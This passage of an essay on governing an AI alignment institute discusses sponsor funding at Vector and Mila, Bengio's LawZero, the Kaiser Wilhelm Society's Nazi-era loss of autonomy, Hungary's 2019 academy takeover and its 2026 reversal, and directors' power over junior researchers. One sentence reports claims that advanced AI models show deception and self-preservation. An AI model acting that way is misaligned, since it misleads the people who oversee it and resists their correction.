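The institutes' main argument is that company money and jobs keep researchers in Canada. Vector reports that 91 per cent of employed graduates from the AI master's programmes it recognises stayed in Ontario. The figure would be more persuasive next to one from before 2017 or for graduates in other technical subjects. It is also weak evidence about doctoral students and professors, whom Vector's founders most feared losing. Balakrishnan did find several leading researchers who had stayed, and Urtasun credited Vector and the university with helping to make pay in Toronto more competitive.

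The defence also relies on public money to offset sponsors' influence. Governments provided 60 per cent of Vector's income in 2024–25, so it could lose every sponsor and still operate on a smaller scale. But public money only offsets that influence if governments and sponsors want different things. Harnack hoped that the state and private donors would keep each other in check. In Canada, governments and sponsors both want companies to adopt AI quickly. Five million dollars of Vector's federal money each year is specifically for commercialisation, and one expected result of the federal agreement with Mila is that partner companies' staff become better able to "use or commercialize" AI. A researcher whose findings would slow adoption could disappoint both kinds of funder.

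### Why LawZero is separate

In March 2025 Bengio announced that he would step down as Mila's scientific director and become an adviser. In June he launched LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research. Hugo Larochelle took over as scientific director that September. He is a former student of Bengio's and had most recently led Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal.

Mila's *Impact Report 2024 2025* says that Bengio founded LawZero in response to evidence that advanced models were developing dangerous capabilities, including deception and self-preservation. LawZero is working on what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world and answer questions truthfully instead of acting on its own. Mila says that LawZero "prioritizes safety over commercial pressures" and that leaving the directorship gives Bengio more time for safety research and international policy.

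There is little evidence that this was a judgement on Mila's sponsors. Mila wrote the phrase about commercial pressures and may well have meant the AI companies' race to release products. Mila also incubated LawZero and remains its operating partner, which would be odd if Bengio had left to escape Mila. Safety research also continues at Mila and Vector. Mila opened a studio for AI safety in 2025, and nine members of the Vector community joined the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

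A more modest conclusion is that an institute with 176 partner organisations and a duty to help them adopt AI is an awkward place for one large project on the dangers of AI. Bengio founded Mila and led it for decades, yet he still chose a separate organisation with a single purpose, LawZero. A less famous researcher would have had more trouble getting either the freedom inside Mila or the money to leave. LawZero is also built around one scientist, so, like other director-centred institutes, it is vulnerable if he leaves.

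Mila kept LawZero's income and 2.6 million dollars of spending out of the main figures in its report, so readers can see that the two organisations are separate. Other institutes could do the same.

### Rules for accepting company money

An alignment institute should limit what any one company pays and what all AI companies pay together. Vector's average sponsor already provides less than 1 per cent of its income, so a cap of, say, 2 per cent on each sponsor would change little, and the combined limit matters more. A bank that sponsors an alignment institute mostly wants AI systems it can trust, while a company that sells them has an interest in particular results. The founders could cap the total from AI developers and their main suppliers and investors at an amount the institute's reserves could replace for several years. Free computing and discounted access to models should count towards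 the cap at their market price, or a company could get round it without paying cash.

Company money should go into a common fund, and scientists with no ties to the sponsors should decide how to spend it after it arrives, so that no sponsor owns a project or a post. The fund would probably be smaller as a result, because many companies will ask Clark's question and decide not to pay. The institute should also stagger the end dates of its agreements, so that sponsors can't all renegotiate together as Vector's can in 2027.

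Contracts should give researchers the right to publish without a sponsor's approval. Vector's rule on inventions is a good start, but owning a result doesn't guarantee the freedom to publish it. A company could have a short, fixed period to repair a security flaw before publication, with no power to extend it or to ask for changes to the conclusions. The same contract should cover access to the company's models. Otherwise a company could accept one critical paper and then withdraw the access needed for the next.

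The institute should publish each sponsor's payments and benefits every year, together with the outside jobs and shareholdings of its directors and senior researchers. Staff who also work for an AI company shouldn't help choose or review studies of that company's systems or those of its competitors. Disclosure won't remove a conflict of interest, but it would let outsiders check whether the institute studies its sponsors' models as often and as critically as other companies' models.

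## How the Kaiser Wilhelm Society lost its self-governance after 1933

In the early 1930s the Kaiser Wilhelm Society was legally private, with several public funders, industrial sponsors and directors who chose their own topics. Yet within about four years of Hitler becoming chancellor in January 1933, it had given up much of its control over its staff, directors and statutes. It kept its institutes and opened new ones, and historians disagree about how far the state had to force it to give up that control.

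### The civil service law

On 7 April 1933 the new government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. The law forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" into retirement and let the state dismiss those it considered politically unreliable. At first it exempted people who had entered the service before the First World War, fought at the front or lost a father or son in the war.

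The Society was a private association, so an institute came under the law only if the state provided over half of its funding, as James and colleagues explain. Haber's institute was above this threshold. Otto Hahn's chemistry institute was funded mostly by industry, and Lise Meitner was able to work there until July 1938. Her Austrian citizenship probably protected her too, since she had to flee after Germany annexed Austria.

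The state's share of the Society's total budget rose from 58.6 per cent in 1930 to 65.5 per cent in 1933, according to *Dem Anwenden muss das Erkennen vorausgehen* (Hoffmann, Kolboske and Renn, 2017). It peaked at 88.4 per cent in 1937. The public money that had rescued the institutes after the inflation therefore also made many of them subject to the law.

The Society's central administration acted quickly. On 27 April it sent the institutes questionnaires about their members' descent and political allegiance. That autumn it reported to the interior ministry that 54 of its 1,061 employees were "non-Aryan", including staff at institutes below the threshold. Historians have since found many more victims. James and colleagues count 126 dismissals, about 11 per cent of the staff. The Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism* describes all 126 as scientists.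 The figure apparently includes some office workers, because two of the four people it says died in concentration camps were women from headquarters.

### Haber's resignation and Planck's policy

Haber's institute suffered more than any other. James and colleagues list 29 people it lost on racial grounds in 1933 and 1934, including secretaries and a laboratory assistant. On 21 April 1933 an official at the Prussian culture ministry threatened to put a state commissioner in charge of the whole Society unless Haber's institute changed its staff by the end of the Easter break. The Society's leaders decided to apply the law strictly to junior and middle-ranking staff, hoping the government would let them keep their most famous Jewish scientists.

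Haber and his department heads, Herbert Freundlich and Michael Polanyi, were exempt from the law and could have stayed. Freundlich and Polanyi asked to retire on 21 April, and Haber followed on 30 April. He wrote that he had always chosen colleagues for their ability and character and would not change this now. He spent his last months in office seeking exemptions and new jobs for his staff, mostly without success. The institute's Haber Fund gave 10,000 marks to people who had lost their posts. Haber died in Basel in January 1934.

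Haber opposed the regime only when the government interfered with his choice of staff. Earlier, on 6 April, he had approved a statement in which the Prussian Academy of Sciences said it had no reason to regret Albert Einstein's resignation.

Max Planck, the Society's president, tried to persuade Haber to stay. On 16 May 1933 he met Hitler. According to an account published under Planck's name in 1947, he spoke up for Haber and told Hitler that some Jews were valuable to humanity and others worthless. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt the quotations in this late account, which Planck's wife may have written. Planck's letter to Hitler of 2 May 1933 is better evidence. It mentions the Society's situation and plans, so at least part of his purpose was to protect the institution.

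Hahn later recalled suggesting a public protest. Planck replied that if 30 professors spoke out, another 150 would declare their support for Hitler the next day because they wanted the vacant posts. He may have been right about the 150, but his argument also gave each professor a reason to wait for others to act first.

Friedrich Glum, who ran the central administration, called the Society's policy "self-coordination" (Selbstgleichschaltung), which meant carrying out the regime's wishes early so that the regime had no reason to intervene. In May 1933 the administration was willing to drop all but three of the Jewish senators. Leopold Koppel, who had paid for Haber's institute, was among those purged.

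The policy may have helped the Society survive. The government considered dissolving it in 1933 and 1934 but did not, and never installed a commissioner. The policy also kept out physicists such as Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who wanted to remake German science along Nazi lines. But Haber still left, and under the policy the Society's own staff carried out the dismissals.

In January 1935 Planck defied the education ministry by holding a memorial service for Haber, which the ministry had forbidden its employees, including university professors, to attend. James and colleagues note that Planck was retired from his university post and that Hahn, who also spoke, ran an institute funded mainly by industry. Hahn read a speech by the chemist Karl Friedrich Bonhoeffer, who taught at a university and had to stay away. Independence from state pay therefore made some difference, but only to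 people who were already willing to defy the ministry.

### How the ministries replaced Haber

In July 1933 the Society asked Hahn to run Haber's institute temporarily. On 4 August the Prussian culture ministry overruled the Society and named Gerhart Jander instead, a chemist from Göttingen who had joined the Nazi party in 1925. The defence ministry supported him because it wanted the institute for weapons research.

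Jander dismissed the scientists who had survived the first purge but kept most of the technicians, whose skills were still useful. He had finished reorganising the institute by the spring of 1934. Rudolf Mentzel, one of his new department heads, soon became head of a division of the education ministry as well, so he was both Jander's subordinate and his superior.

In 1935 the education ministry replaced Jander with another of his department heads, Peter Adolf Thiessen. Planck had proposed three respected chemists, including the Nobel laureate Hans Fischer, but the ministry wanted military research to continue. Planck recorded that the appointment was made in an "unusual manner" and accepted it. The Society had lost its most important right, the right to choose the director, at one of its first two institutes.

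### New statutes and presidents from industry

When Planck's second term ended in 1936, the Society wanted the chemist Carl Bosch to succeed him. Bosch had a Nobel Prize and chaired the supervisory board of the chemical company IG Farben. That December the education ministry agreed to accept him if the Society wrote the leadership principle (Führerprinzip) into its statutes. The members adopted the new statutes in June 1937. These placed the Society under the minister's supervision, let the minister appoint the president on the Senate's proposal, and called the president the Society's "leader".

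The Society's negotiators won some changes. The ministry's draft limited membership to people "of Aryan descent", while the final text required a claim to Reich citizenship. This made little practical difference, because the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 had already stripped Jews of that citizenship.

Bosch rejected antisemitism and wrote letters in support of Jewish scientists. He also welcomed Hitler's economic policy, and his company had a government contract for synthetic fuel. He was rarely in Berlin and left most decisions to Ernst Telschow, a Nazi party member since May 1933 who took over the central administration from Glum in 1937. Telschow also coordinated research for the Four Year Plan, the regime's programme to prepare the economy for war. After Bosch died in April 1940, Telschow ran the Society alone for more than a year.

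In July 1941 the Senate elected Albert Vögler president. He was a steel industrialist who sat with the Nazi party in parliament without belonging to it, and the Society's only non-scientist president. He defended the Society's freedom from the education ministry better than Planck had, and in November he told the ministry that the president was not bound by any ministry's instructions. He could do this because the war economy needed him and the institutes, and he used the position to organise weapons research.

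The army's seizure of the physics institute shows how much bargaining power the Society still had. Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and soon after the war began the Army Ordnance Office took formal control of the institute for work on uranium. When its Dutch director, Peter Debye, refused to take the German citizenship required to lead a war project, the authorities barred him from the building and he left for the United States. Early in 1942 the Ordnance Office tried to influence the choice of his successor, but the Society's leaders and the institute's staff secured the post for Werner Heisenberg, who was already guiding the uranium research. The Society got the institute back that July.

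### What the institutes did and what they received

The worst crimes involved the life sciences. Eugen Fischer, the founding director of the institute for anthropology, helped draft racial laws and taught racial doctrine to lawyers and doctors. In 1943 his successor, Otmar von Verschuer, began a study of blood proteins using samples from Auschwitz. Josef Mengele, a camp doctor there and Verschuer's former doctoral student, supplied the samples and also sent him specimens from murdered prisoners.

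The institutes for brain research and psychiatry obtained brain tissue from institutions that killed patients under the regime's "euthanasia" programme. Some of the specimens stayed in a Max Planck institute's collection for decades. After the historian Götz Aly exposed their origin in the 1980s, the Max Planck Society had them buried in Munich in 1990.

Many other institutes worked for the war. Six did research on poison gas or protection against it, and in 1944 the institute for plant breeding moved its work on rubber plants to Auschwitz, where it used women prisoners as forced labour. Hoffmann and colleagues count 29 institutes and research stations in the Society at the start of the Nazi regime and 42 later.

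The historian Rüdiger Hachtmann traced the money. The table is based on Hachtmann (2007), in *Der Ertrag eines erfolgreichen Wissenschaftsmanagements*.

| Institute | Period | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1938 to 1944 | more than doubled |
| Physics of the stratosphere | 1938–39 to 1943–44 | tripled |
| Physical chemistry (formerly Haber's) | 1929–30 to 1944 | +68% |
| Foreign public law and international law | 1929–30 to 1944 | −21% |

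The figures leave out most DFG grants and the secret funds that some directors hid from the auditors, so actual incomes could be much higher. During the war, an official priority rating also mattered more than cash, because it determined whether an institute could keep its staff and get equipment. Even so, it is clear that institutes useful for weapons, substitute materials or food production mostly grew, while those for law and the humanities fell behind.

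### Coercion or self-mobilisation

For decades the Society's former scientists and their successors described its Nazi years as a time of coercion and survival. In 1961 Adolf Butenandt, then president of the Max Planck Society, said that the principle of keeping a distance from the state had proved itself after 1933. Kraft, Renn and colleagues, in *Selbstverständnis, Selbstdarstellung und Vergangenheitspolitik*, point out that he mentioned the expelled scientists in only one sentence and didn't explain why they had left. Butenandt was hardly neutral, since he had become director of the institute for biochemistry in 1936, after the civil service law forced Carl Neuberg out of the post. He had also helped write a defence of Verschuer in 1949.

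In 1997 Hubert Markl, the first president from outside the Max Planck Society, appointed a commission to investigate. Its leaders, Reinhard Rürup of Berlin and Wolfgang Schieder of Cologne, were historians who didn't belong to the society. The society paid for the research and opened all its archives, but let them direct the work. Over about six years the project produced 18 books and 28 preliminary papers. The commission found that researchers had often cooperated willingly with the regime because its goals suited their scientific interests. This contradicted what the society's presidents had said for decades, which is some evidence that the society's funding didn't make the historians more lenient. In 2001 Markl apologised to survivors of the experiments.

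Hachtmann (2010) argues in *Im Spannungsfeld zwischen Staat und Wissenschaft* that the regime wanted such cooperation because the National Socialists were anti-intellectual but not hostile to science. They wanted experts who worked for their goals and stayed out of political debate. The Society's independence was therefore an asset. In 1934 Fritz Todt, who was in charge of road building, preferred to give research contracts to the Society's silicate institute, partly because membership of the Society guaranteed scientific independence. The essay collection *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism* takes up a similar idea from the historian Mitchell Ash, who treats science and politics as resources for each other.

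The evidence for coercion is strongest for the dismissals, the takeover of Haber's institute and the new statutes, and much weaker for the research. The Society itself proposed a joint committee on national defence to the military at the end of 1933, and it still had enough power in 1942 to get its way over Heisenberg. But by the time the large military budgets arrived, the regime had already forced out many of the people most likely to object, and their successors owed their posts to it.

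The Society lost its self-governance even though it had several funders. The education, food and aviation ministries all paid, so no single ministry controlled it, and industry still gave 1.6 million marks in 1940, about 15 per cent of the budget. But these funders competed for the Society's services instead of restraining one another, because rearmament suited them all. A government could value an independent alignment institute for similar reasons if the institute's work also made military AI systems more reliable.

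### What the directors' power did

A director's control over staff, topics and money could protect people, but few directors used it that way, and Haber failed when he tried. In 1938 the Society took in the physicist Erich Regener, who had lost his university chair because his wife had Jewish ancestors, along with the stratospheric research station he had founded. This gave him a refuge, though the aviation ministry paid for most of the work and rocket engineers could use the results.

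Other directors used their freedom to serve the regime. In May 1933 Wilhelm Eitel of the silicate institute was already calling for a central organisation of science that put rearmament first. Richard Kuhn, who directed chemistry at the institute for medical research, and Thiessen controlled nearly all the grants for their parts of chemistry at the Reich Research Council, which the state had founded to fund military research. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the two men's influence partly to their freedom in spending their institutes' budgets. Kuhn approved money for experiments in which the doctor Otto Bickenbach exposed prisoners at the Natzweiler concentration camp to phosgene gas, killing at least four. It is unclear from the surviving files what Kuhn knew at the time, but after the war he defended the experiments as thorough.

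The director-centred structure also made it easy for the ministries to take control of an institute. Since the director hired the scientists and set the programme, the ministries didn't need to negotiate with anyone else once they had replaced Haber. In about six months Jander changed both the staff and the purpose of an institute that Haber had built up over two decades. A board of equal directors would have slowed this down, because the ministries would have had to replace several people, but it might not have changed the result, since Haber's two department heads resigned before he did.

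### Which safeguards would have helped

More private income would have kept some institutes below the public funding threshold at which the civil service law applied. This would have given their staff time to find posts abroad, but only as a delay, as Meitner's case shows. If a binding rule had prevented anyone from becoming a director against the scientists' vote, the ministry would have had to break it openly to impose Jander. The Max Planck Society's Sections have a similar near-veto today.

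Funding tied to individual researchers would probably have helped the victims more. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American funder of the institutes, awarded fellowships to individuals, and the geneticist and physicist Max Delbrück used one to leave for the United States in 1937. A founder could set aside a reserve abroad to pay dismissed researchers for several years, which would also let people without Haber's reputation resign. An outside ethics board required to trace the origin of every human sample could have exposed the research on murdered patients, but only if the regime had let it work.

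Statutes could not ensure that courts would enforce them against the government, or that members would refuse its demands. The Society's own members voted for the leadership principle in 1937. Planck and Glum also weighed each concession against the loss of the whole Society, which made almost any concession look acceptable. Founders can write down in advance which demands should lead to an institute's closure, such as dismissing staff for their descent, but the leaders in office would still have to close it.

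## How Hungary took the research institutes from its academy in 2019

In 2019, Viktor Orbán's government took 15 research institutes away from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, a learned society that elects its own leaders. The academy had run the institutes on basic funding that it could spend as it chose, much as the Max Planck Society does. The government ended this arrangement in a little over a year, first through the budget and then by law. Unlike the dictatorship to which the Kaiser Wilhelm Society gave way, Hungary belonged to the European Union and had a constitutional court.

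### Control of the budget

In June 2018 László Palkovics, the minister for innovation and technology, wanted to move a large part of the academy's public money to his ministry. The academy (MTA) put the disputed sum at 28 billion forints, of which 17.1 billion (about 53 million euros) covered the institutes' running costs and researchers' pay. The academy's president, the mathematician László Lovász, tried to keep control of at least this part. Parliament passed the 2019 budget on 20 July, and by September the academy thought its talks with the ministry had stalled (MTA, *The Academy considers negotiations with the Ministry for Innovation and Technology stalled*, 2018).

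In December Lovász announced that the ministry was withholding about half of the institutes' funding for the first quarter of 2019 until the two sides agreed, Budapest Business Journal reported. This money was for materials and other running costs, not salaries. Palkovics did not attend the academy's general assembly on 6 December but sent a letter. Research Professional News (2018) quoted his promise to "guarantee the salaries for the workers in research institutes" until a new structure began. He expected the academy to cover the operating costs.

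From 1 January 2019 the institutes had no operating budget. The academy complained that the freeze was affecting maintenance, the purchase of materials and a programme to bring Hungarian scientists home, according to Research Professional News (2019). It also complained about pay, despite the minister's promise.

Palkovics put the academy under financial pressure without forbidding any research. His promise to cover wages avoided mass dismissals, but the academy's leaders still had to find money for work they could no longer fund. The Max Planck Society has many public funders, so a single ministry is less able to put it under this kind of pressure.

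### The agreement that didn't hold

On 8 March 2019 the academy agreed in principle to give up its institutes. In return, the institutes would stay together and keep the academy's name, and the academy would formally keep its assets (Index, *Hungarian Academy of Science caves in to government pressure*, 2019). Under the letter of intent, the institutes would become independent in January 2020 under a new governing body, most of whose members would come from the scientific community (Daily News Hungary, *MTA head, minister sign letter of intent*).

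The ministry agreed to fund the institutes until 31 May. After that, funding would continue at the 2019 level only once the two sides reached a final agreement. This deadline hurt the academy much more than the ministry, because only the academy had institutes to run.

In April, working groups from both sides agreed that a small board should run the network. The talks then broke down, and in early June Palkovics published a draft law to take over the institutes on 1 August, according to Science|Business' *Hungarian government to take over research institutes of the Academy of Sciences* (2019). In MTA's *Resolution by the leaders of the academy research network*, the institutes' directors objected, with only two abstentions, that the draft matched neither the earlier agreements nor the German models the minister kept citing.

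Parliament passed the law on 2 July with 131 votes in favour. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government tightens grip on Hungarian Academy of Sciences* (2019) reported 53 votes against and three abstentions, while Science|Business' *Parliament votes to give Hungarian government control over Academy of Sciences* (2019) reported 31 against. President János Áder signed the law on 12 July, and it took effect in September.

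### The new board and the academy's property

The law created the Eötvös Loránd Research Network (ELKH) to run all 15 institutes. The academy and the government each chose six of the network's 13 board members, and the academy's president and the minister jointly proposed the chair. The prime minister formally appointed all 13, according to Index (2019). The academy had expected scientists to hold the majority. Some of the government's delegates could also be scientists, but the academy could be sure of only six votes.

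The first chair was Miklós Maróth, a classicist and member of the academy, who received a five-year term. Palkovics said he and Lovász had nominated Maróth together and there had been "no pressure whatsoever", according to Daily News Hungary's *Classicist tapped to head former MTA research institutions*. The joint proposal gave the academy a veto over the chair. The law also set up a science policy council, led by the minister, to advise on the general direction of research.

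The academy kept its members and the ownership of its buildings and equipment, but it had to let ELKH use whatever the institutes were using, free of charge. The academy had planned to spend 56.2 billion forints in 2019. The draft budget for 2020 gave it 16.9 billion, less than a third of that amount, and gave ELKH 48.5 billion (Index, 2019).

The order of these steps helps explain why the academy lost. The government began with the budget, which it could change in the yearly vote without passing any law about the institutes. Under pressure from the lack of money, the academy then agreed to give up the institutes in exchange for promises about the board and the property. After that it had little left to bargain with, and the law contained weaker versions of both promises. The academy's last protection was ownership of the property, but this helped little because it could neither charge rent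 nor refuse access.

This suggests that the founders of an alignment institute should protect its grant payments before its premises. A law could require the treasury to pay the grant directly to the institute in fixed instalments, so that no ministry could withhold it during a dispute. A reserve covering a year's running costs would also give the institute's leaders time to refuse a bad agreement.

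### The government's case

The government argued that the old system was inefficient and that publicly funded research should produce more patents and help the economy. The Hungarian government promised another 32 billion forints for research and innovation in 2020. Orbán wrote to researchers that the changes would move Hungary up the EU's innovation rankings. The government also claimed that the institutes would gain autonomy, because parliament would govern them instead of a body of elected academicians.

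The budget did grow, with the academy and ELKH together due to receive 65.4 billion forints in 2020, 16 per cent more than the academy had planned to spend in 2019. But the government could have given the extra money to the academy, or offered it for applied research, without changing who ran the institutes. If the problem was inefficiency, the government might have started with the weakest institutes, but the law moved all 15. The claim about autonomy is also hard to reconcile with a board whose members the prime minister appointed.

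Palkovics also presented the reform as a copy of the German system. After talks in Berlin, he said he wanted a network with the same structure as Germany's research institutes, according to the Hungarian Government. He told the head of the Leibniz Association that Hungary was doing "nothing more" than Germany had done in 1991 and 1992, when it reorganised the East German academy.

In an open letter to Orbán, the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany called the claim that the new structure followed the Max Planck model "factually inaccurate". Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, signed the letter. The Alliance pointed out that Germany's independent science council had rigorously evaluated the East German institutes before many of them joined the Leibniz Association, where they immediately received scientific autonomy and reliable funding. It expected the Hungarian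 network, by contrast, to depend almost entirely on project money under political control.

The signatories had an interest in defending their own system, but it is clearly governed differently from Hungary's. Serving politicians are a small minority in the Max Planck Society's Senate, and the head of government doesn't appoint the other members.

### Objections in Hungary and abroad

The academy objected that the new structure and funding threatened scientific freedom. Its researchers feared most for basic science and for social scientists who studied politically sensitive subjects such as migration. Dezső Miklós, deputy director of the Rényi Institute of Mathematics, told Science|Business that the humanities and social sciences might be "killed" or confined to areas the minister considered successful. His institute had just won a large grant from the European Research Council, and it was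 unclear how the project would fit into the new structure.

Academies abroad mostly raised the same concern. Academia Europaea's *Statement on the situation of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences* asked the government to respect the Haldane principle and to stop labelling critical research on policy as political. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, called the law an attack on academic freedom. By the time of the Alliance's letter, critics had published more than thirty open letters. The letters didn't stop the law, and Miklós thought only the EU or its more powerful members could have.

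### From ELKH to HUN-REN

ELKH took the name HUN-REN in 2023. A new statute then made the state HUN-REN's founder and let the minister act on the state's behalf. Under HUN-REN's *Hungarian Research Network Law* (2024), the founding deed had to name the board's members and its president, who had to be a scholar. This gave the government direct influence over the first board. In October 2025 the network became a separate body with special legal status.

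The network also lost its centres for the humanities, social sciences, linguistics, and economics and regional studies, which went to Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest. These centres had about 1,200 staff in 2026, compared with about 4,000 at HUN-REN, according to 24.hu's *Októberben egyesülhet újra a kutatóhálózat az Akadémia alatt* (2026). They survived, despite fears in 2019 that they would not. But Viktor Lőrincz, who chairs the Academy Staff Forum, a group representing researchers, said that their staff had not received pay rises comparable to those at HUN-REN and were still waiting for money due since 2025.

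Ownership and use of the buildings remained a problem. In its explanation of a 2026 bill, the government calls the rules on their use between 2019 and 2026 unsatisfactory. Under the same bill the buildings "remain" in state ownership, which implies that the academy had by then lost title to at least some of the property it was supposed to keep.

### Money, departures and output

HUN-REN's funding rose sharply in its last years under Orbán. 444's *Újra az MTA-hoz kerülhet a kutatóhálózat, a HUN-REN neve is megváltozik* (2026) put state support at 40 billion forints in 2024 and 89 billion in 2026, although the ministry and the academy put the 2026 figure at 85 billion. The 2024 figure was a low starting point, below the 48.5 billion planned for ELKH in 2020 even before adjusting for inflation, though the two amounts may not cover the same things.

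In December 2025 the government signed a 25-year framework agreement with HUN-REN. According to Magyar Hírlap's *Keretmegállapodást írt alá Hankó Balázs* (2025), the agreement came with a contract for 523 billion forints up to 2031, and from 2027 half of the yearly sum would depend on performance. This is more secure than the project funding the German organisations had predicted, but a director could then rely on only half of the money in advance.

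More money for the network didn't necessarily mean good pay. Pénzcentrum's *Megelégelték a megalázó fizetéseket a magyar tudósok* (2026) reported that in April 2026 staff representatives put the median take-home pay of full-time researchers at barely 375,000 forints a month. They complained that much of this pay depended on opaque performance criteria. Gábor Kecskeméti, the academy's newly elected secretary-general, said that the academy had managed the institutes with 10 or 12 people, while HUN-REN had built up layers of departments. He had worked at one of the institutes, but he also spoke for the academy, which wanted them back.

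The evidence on departures is weak. According to Qubit's *Pósfai Mihály* (2026), the academy's new president, Mihály Pósfai, cited surveys in which young Hungarian researchers abroad wanted a change of government, predictable conditions and decent salaries before they would return. The surveys explain why researchers stayed abroad but don't show how many left because of the takeover. Hungary's exclusion from the EU's Horizon research programme, which Pósfai called a huge disadvantage, could also have driven people abroad.

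It is also too early to blame or credit the takeover for changes in output. ELKH gave parliament indicators for 2019 and 2020, but much of the work published in those years must have begun under the academy. A fair test would compare the institutes with similar ones in neighbouring countries over a longer period.

### After the April 2026 election

Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Two weeks later HUN-REN's president, Balázs Gulyás, and its chief executive, Roland Jakab, said in an interview that returning to the academy would be a catastrophe. Lovász, who had joined HUN-REN's international advisory board in November 2025, resigned in protest, as 444 reported in *Lemondott a HUN-REN tudományos tanácsadó testületi tagságáról Lovász László* (2026).

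In May the new science minister, Zoltán Tanács, publicly called on Gulyás and Jakab to resign. They left by mutual agreement on 21 October, and the mathematician András Stipsicz became interim president. A minister had again put pressure on the institutes' leaders, although this time the staff organisations also wanted a change.

In July the ministry and the academy agreed that the academy should take over the founder's rights directly. They feared that even a temporary transfer to the state could endanger EU grants, according to MTA's *A unified Hungarian research network under the Hungarian Academy of Sciences* (2026). They planned to have the law in force by the end of October but missed that date. The government published a draft on 13 November and sent the bill to parliament on 17 November, before the public consultation was due to end on 21 November, according to Infostart's *Hét évvel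 ezelőtti döntést fordítana vissza a kormány* (2026). As of 18 November, the bill was still before parliament.

The table compares the 2019 law with the bill, using details from Infostart's *Elindult a társadalmi egyeztetés az akadémiai kutatóhálózatról* (2026).

| | 2019 law | November 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Government's delegates | 6 of 13 | 3 of 11 |
| Academy's delegates | 6 of 13 | 3 of 11 |
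| Institute heads' delegates | None | 3 of 11 |
| Trade union's delegates | None | 1 of 11 |
| Chair | Proposed jointly by the academy and the minister | Chosen through an open competition |
| Money | The network's own budget chapter | A separate item in the academy's budget chapter |
| Buildings | Owned by the academy, used free of charge by the network | Owned by the state, managed by the network |

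The four centres at ELTE would rejoin the network on 1 February 2027, after a decision by the university's Senate. The government's draft budget for 2027 includes 90.8 billion forints for the network, slightly more than the previous government had promised for that year.

The Academy Staff Forum wants the government to withdraw the bill and Tanács to leave his post. It complains that the bill would give the academy only a nominal role and its general assembly no real powers, as Világgazdaság's *Váratlan* (2026) reported. Lőrincz would rather put the institutes back under the older law on the academy, with some corrections, than amend the HUN-REN statute. Tanács replied that he had consulted widely and that the ministry had worked 189 pages of comments into the bill, according to Infostart's *Üdvözli a forrásnövelést az Akadémia Dolgozók Fóruma, de vannak még kritikái HUN-REN-ügyben* (2026).

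The academy wouldn't control the board, as the forum says, but the academy and the institute heads would together have six of the 11 votes, so scientists could outvote the minister's delegates if they agreed among themselves. The government's ownership of the buildings is a bigger weakness. The bill would return the institutes' money to the academy's budget and reduce the government's share of the board, but a future government that wanted the institutes back would already own their buildings.

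## Limiting a director's power over staff

The rules that protect a director from ministers and sponsors don't protect junior researchers from the director. At a Max Planck institute, a director can be a doctoral student's employer, head of department and thesis supervisor. The director approves the topic, decides whether to extend the contract and usually has the final say on authorship. The student will later need a reference from the director, since few others know the work well enough to write one.

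### How dependence builds up

Most supervisors in science have some of these powers, and each has a reasonable purpose, but combining them is dangerous. A postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after the doctorate) who disputes the order of authors on a paper can lose the next contract, and one who leaves in protest may also lose the topic, the data and the director's reference.

Schraudner, Striebing and Hochfeld (2019), in *Work Culture and Work Atmosphere in the Max Planck Society*, list such imbalances of power as a risk factor for bullying. They add that some contracts at the society end before the student can finish the dissertation, and that nobody can be sure in advance that research will produce publishable results. A student may therefore have to ask for a contract extension while having few results to show.

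The contract also affects many foreign employees' right to stay in Germany. The society has about 3,000 postdocs, according to their network, PostdocNet. Three-quarters come from abroad, and half of those come from outside the EU. Roughly 1,100 postdocs may therefore have to leave the country if a director doesn't renew their contracts.

Junior researchers rarely report scientific misconduct, including unfair treatment over authorship. PhDnet's *Survey on the situation of Doctoral researchers in the Max Planck Society* drew 2,522 replies. Up to 23 per cent of respondents had witnessed or taken part in scientific misconduct, but only 5 per cent had ever reported any. Authorship conflicts were the second most common kind, after sloppy work. Some of those who hadn't reported misconduct had taken part in it themselves, so fear of a supervisor isn't the only explanation.

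### Garching and Leipzig in 2018

The society learned in 2016 of bullying complaints against a director at its institute for astrophysics in Garching and arranged coaching for her. Der Spiegel made the allegations public in February 2018. *Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics hit by bullying allegations* (Physics World, 2018) reports that the director said she came from a generation used to very high-pressure supervision and had changed her behaviour substantially since the complaints. She apologised to her group. Martin Stratmann, then the society's president, conceded that the society should have dealt with the complaints more effectively. The society hired an outside law firm to receive new ones.

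In May 2018 the institute surveyed its students and postdocs anonymously. Of the 115 people it contacted, 61 replied, and 84 per cent of those who replied were satisfied or very satisfied with their supervisors. Three reported bullying and two reported sexual harassment. The result is mildly reassuring, but nearly half of the researchers didn't reply, and the survey missed anyone who had already left because of a bad experience.

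The second case concerned a director at the institute for human cognitive and brain sciences in Leipzig. In BuzzFeed News' *She Is The World's Most Renowned Empathy Researcher*, 11 current and former employees described a hostile workplace, especially for pregnant women. Five said she punished people who crossed her, including by taking away their co-authorship. Staff also said she pressed them hard to produce results that fitted her hypotheses. Through her lawyer, the director acknowledged "inadequate emotional communication" under stress but denied the other allegations. She said her department also used results that didn't confirm its hypotheses. The society said nobody had filed a formal complaint of scientific misconduct.

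The allegation about results, if true, would be the most serious one for the research. A junior researcher who depends on a director for the next contract has a reason to withhold data that contradict the director's theory. In alignment research, those data could show that the director's preferred safety method doesn't work.

The Leipzig staff had trouble finding anyone independent to complain to. Many said they had gone to the institute's ombudsperson and equal opportunities officer, who told them to reach an amicable agreement with the director. The ombudspersons were employees of the institute. The department's staff wrote a joint statement for the scientific advisory board before its visit in February 2017. The society says it first heard of the allegations through this outside assessment, after which it gave the matter to a vice president.

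Mediation followed. Staff claimed that the director had chosen the mediator herself, and that the final agreement would have stopped them from speaking "spontaneously" to journalists. They refused to sign it. The director took a sabbatical in late 2017, and in August 2018 the society still planned for her to return with less money and fewer staff.

Coaching and mediation can help when two people of similar standing have fallen out, or when a supervisor wants to improve, but they are much less suitable when one person decides whether the other has a job next year.

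### The staff survey of 2019

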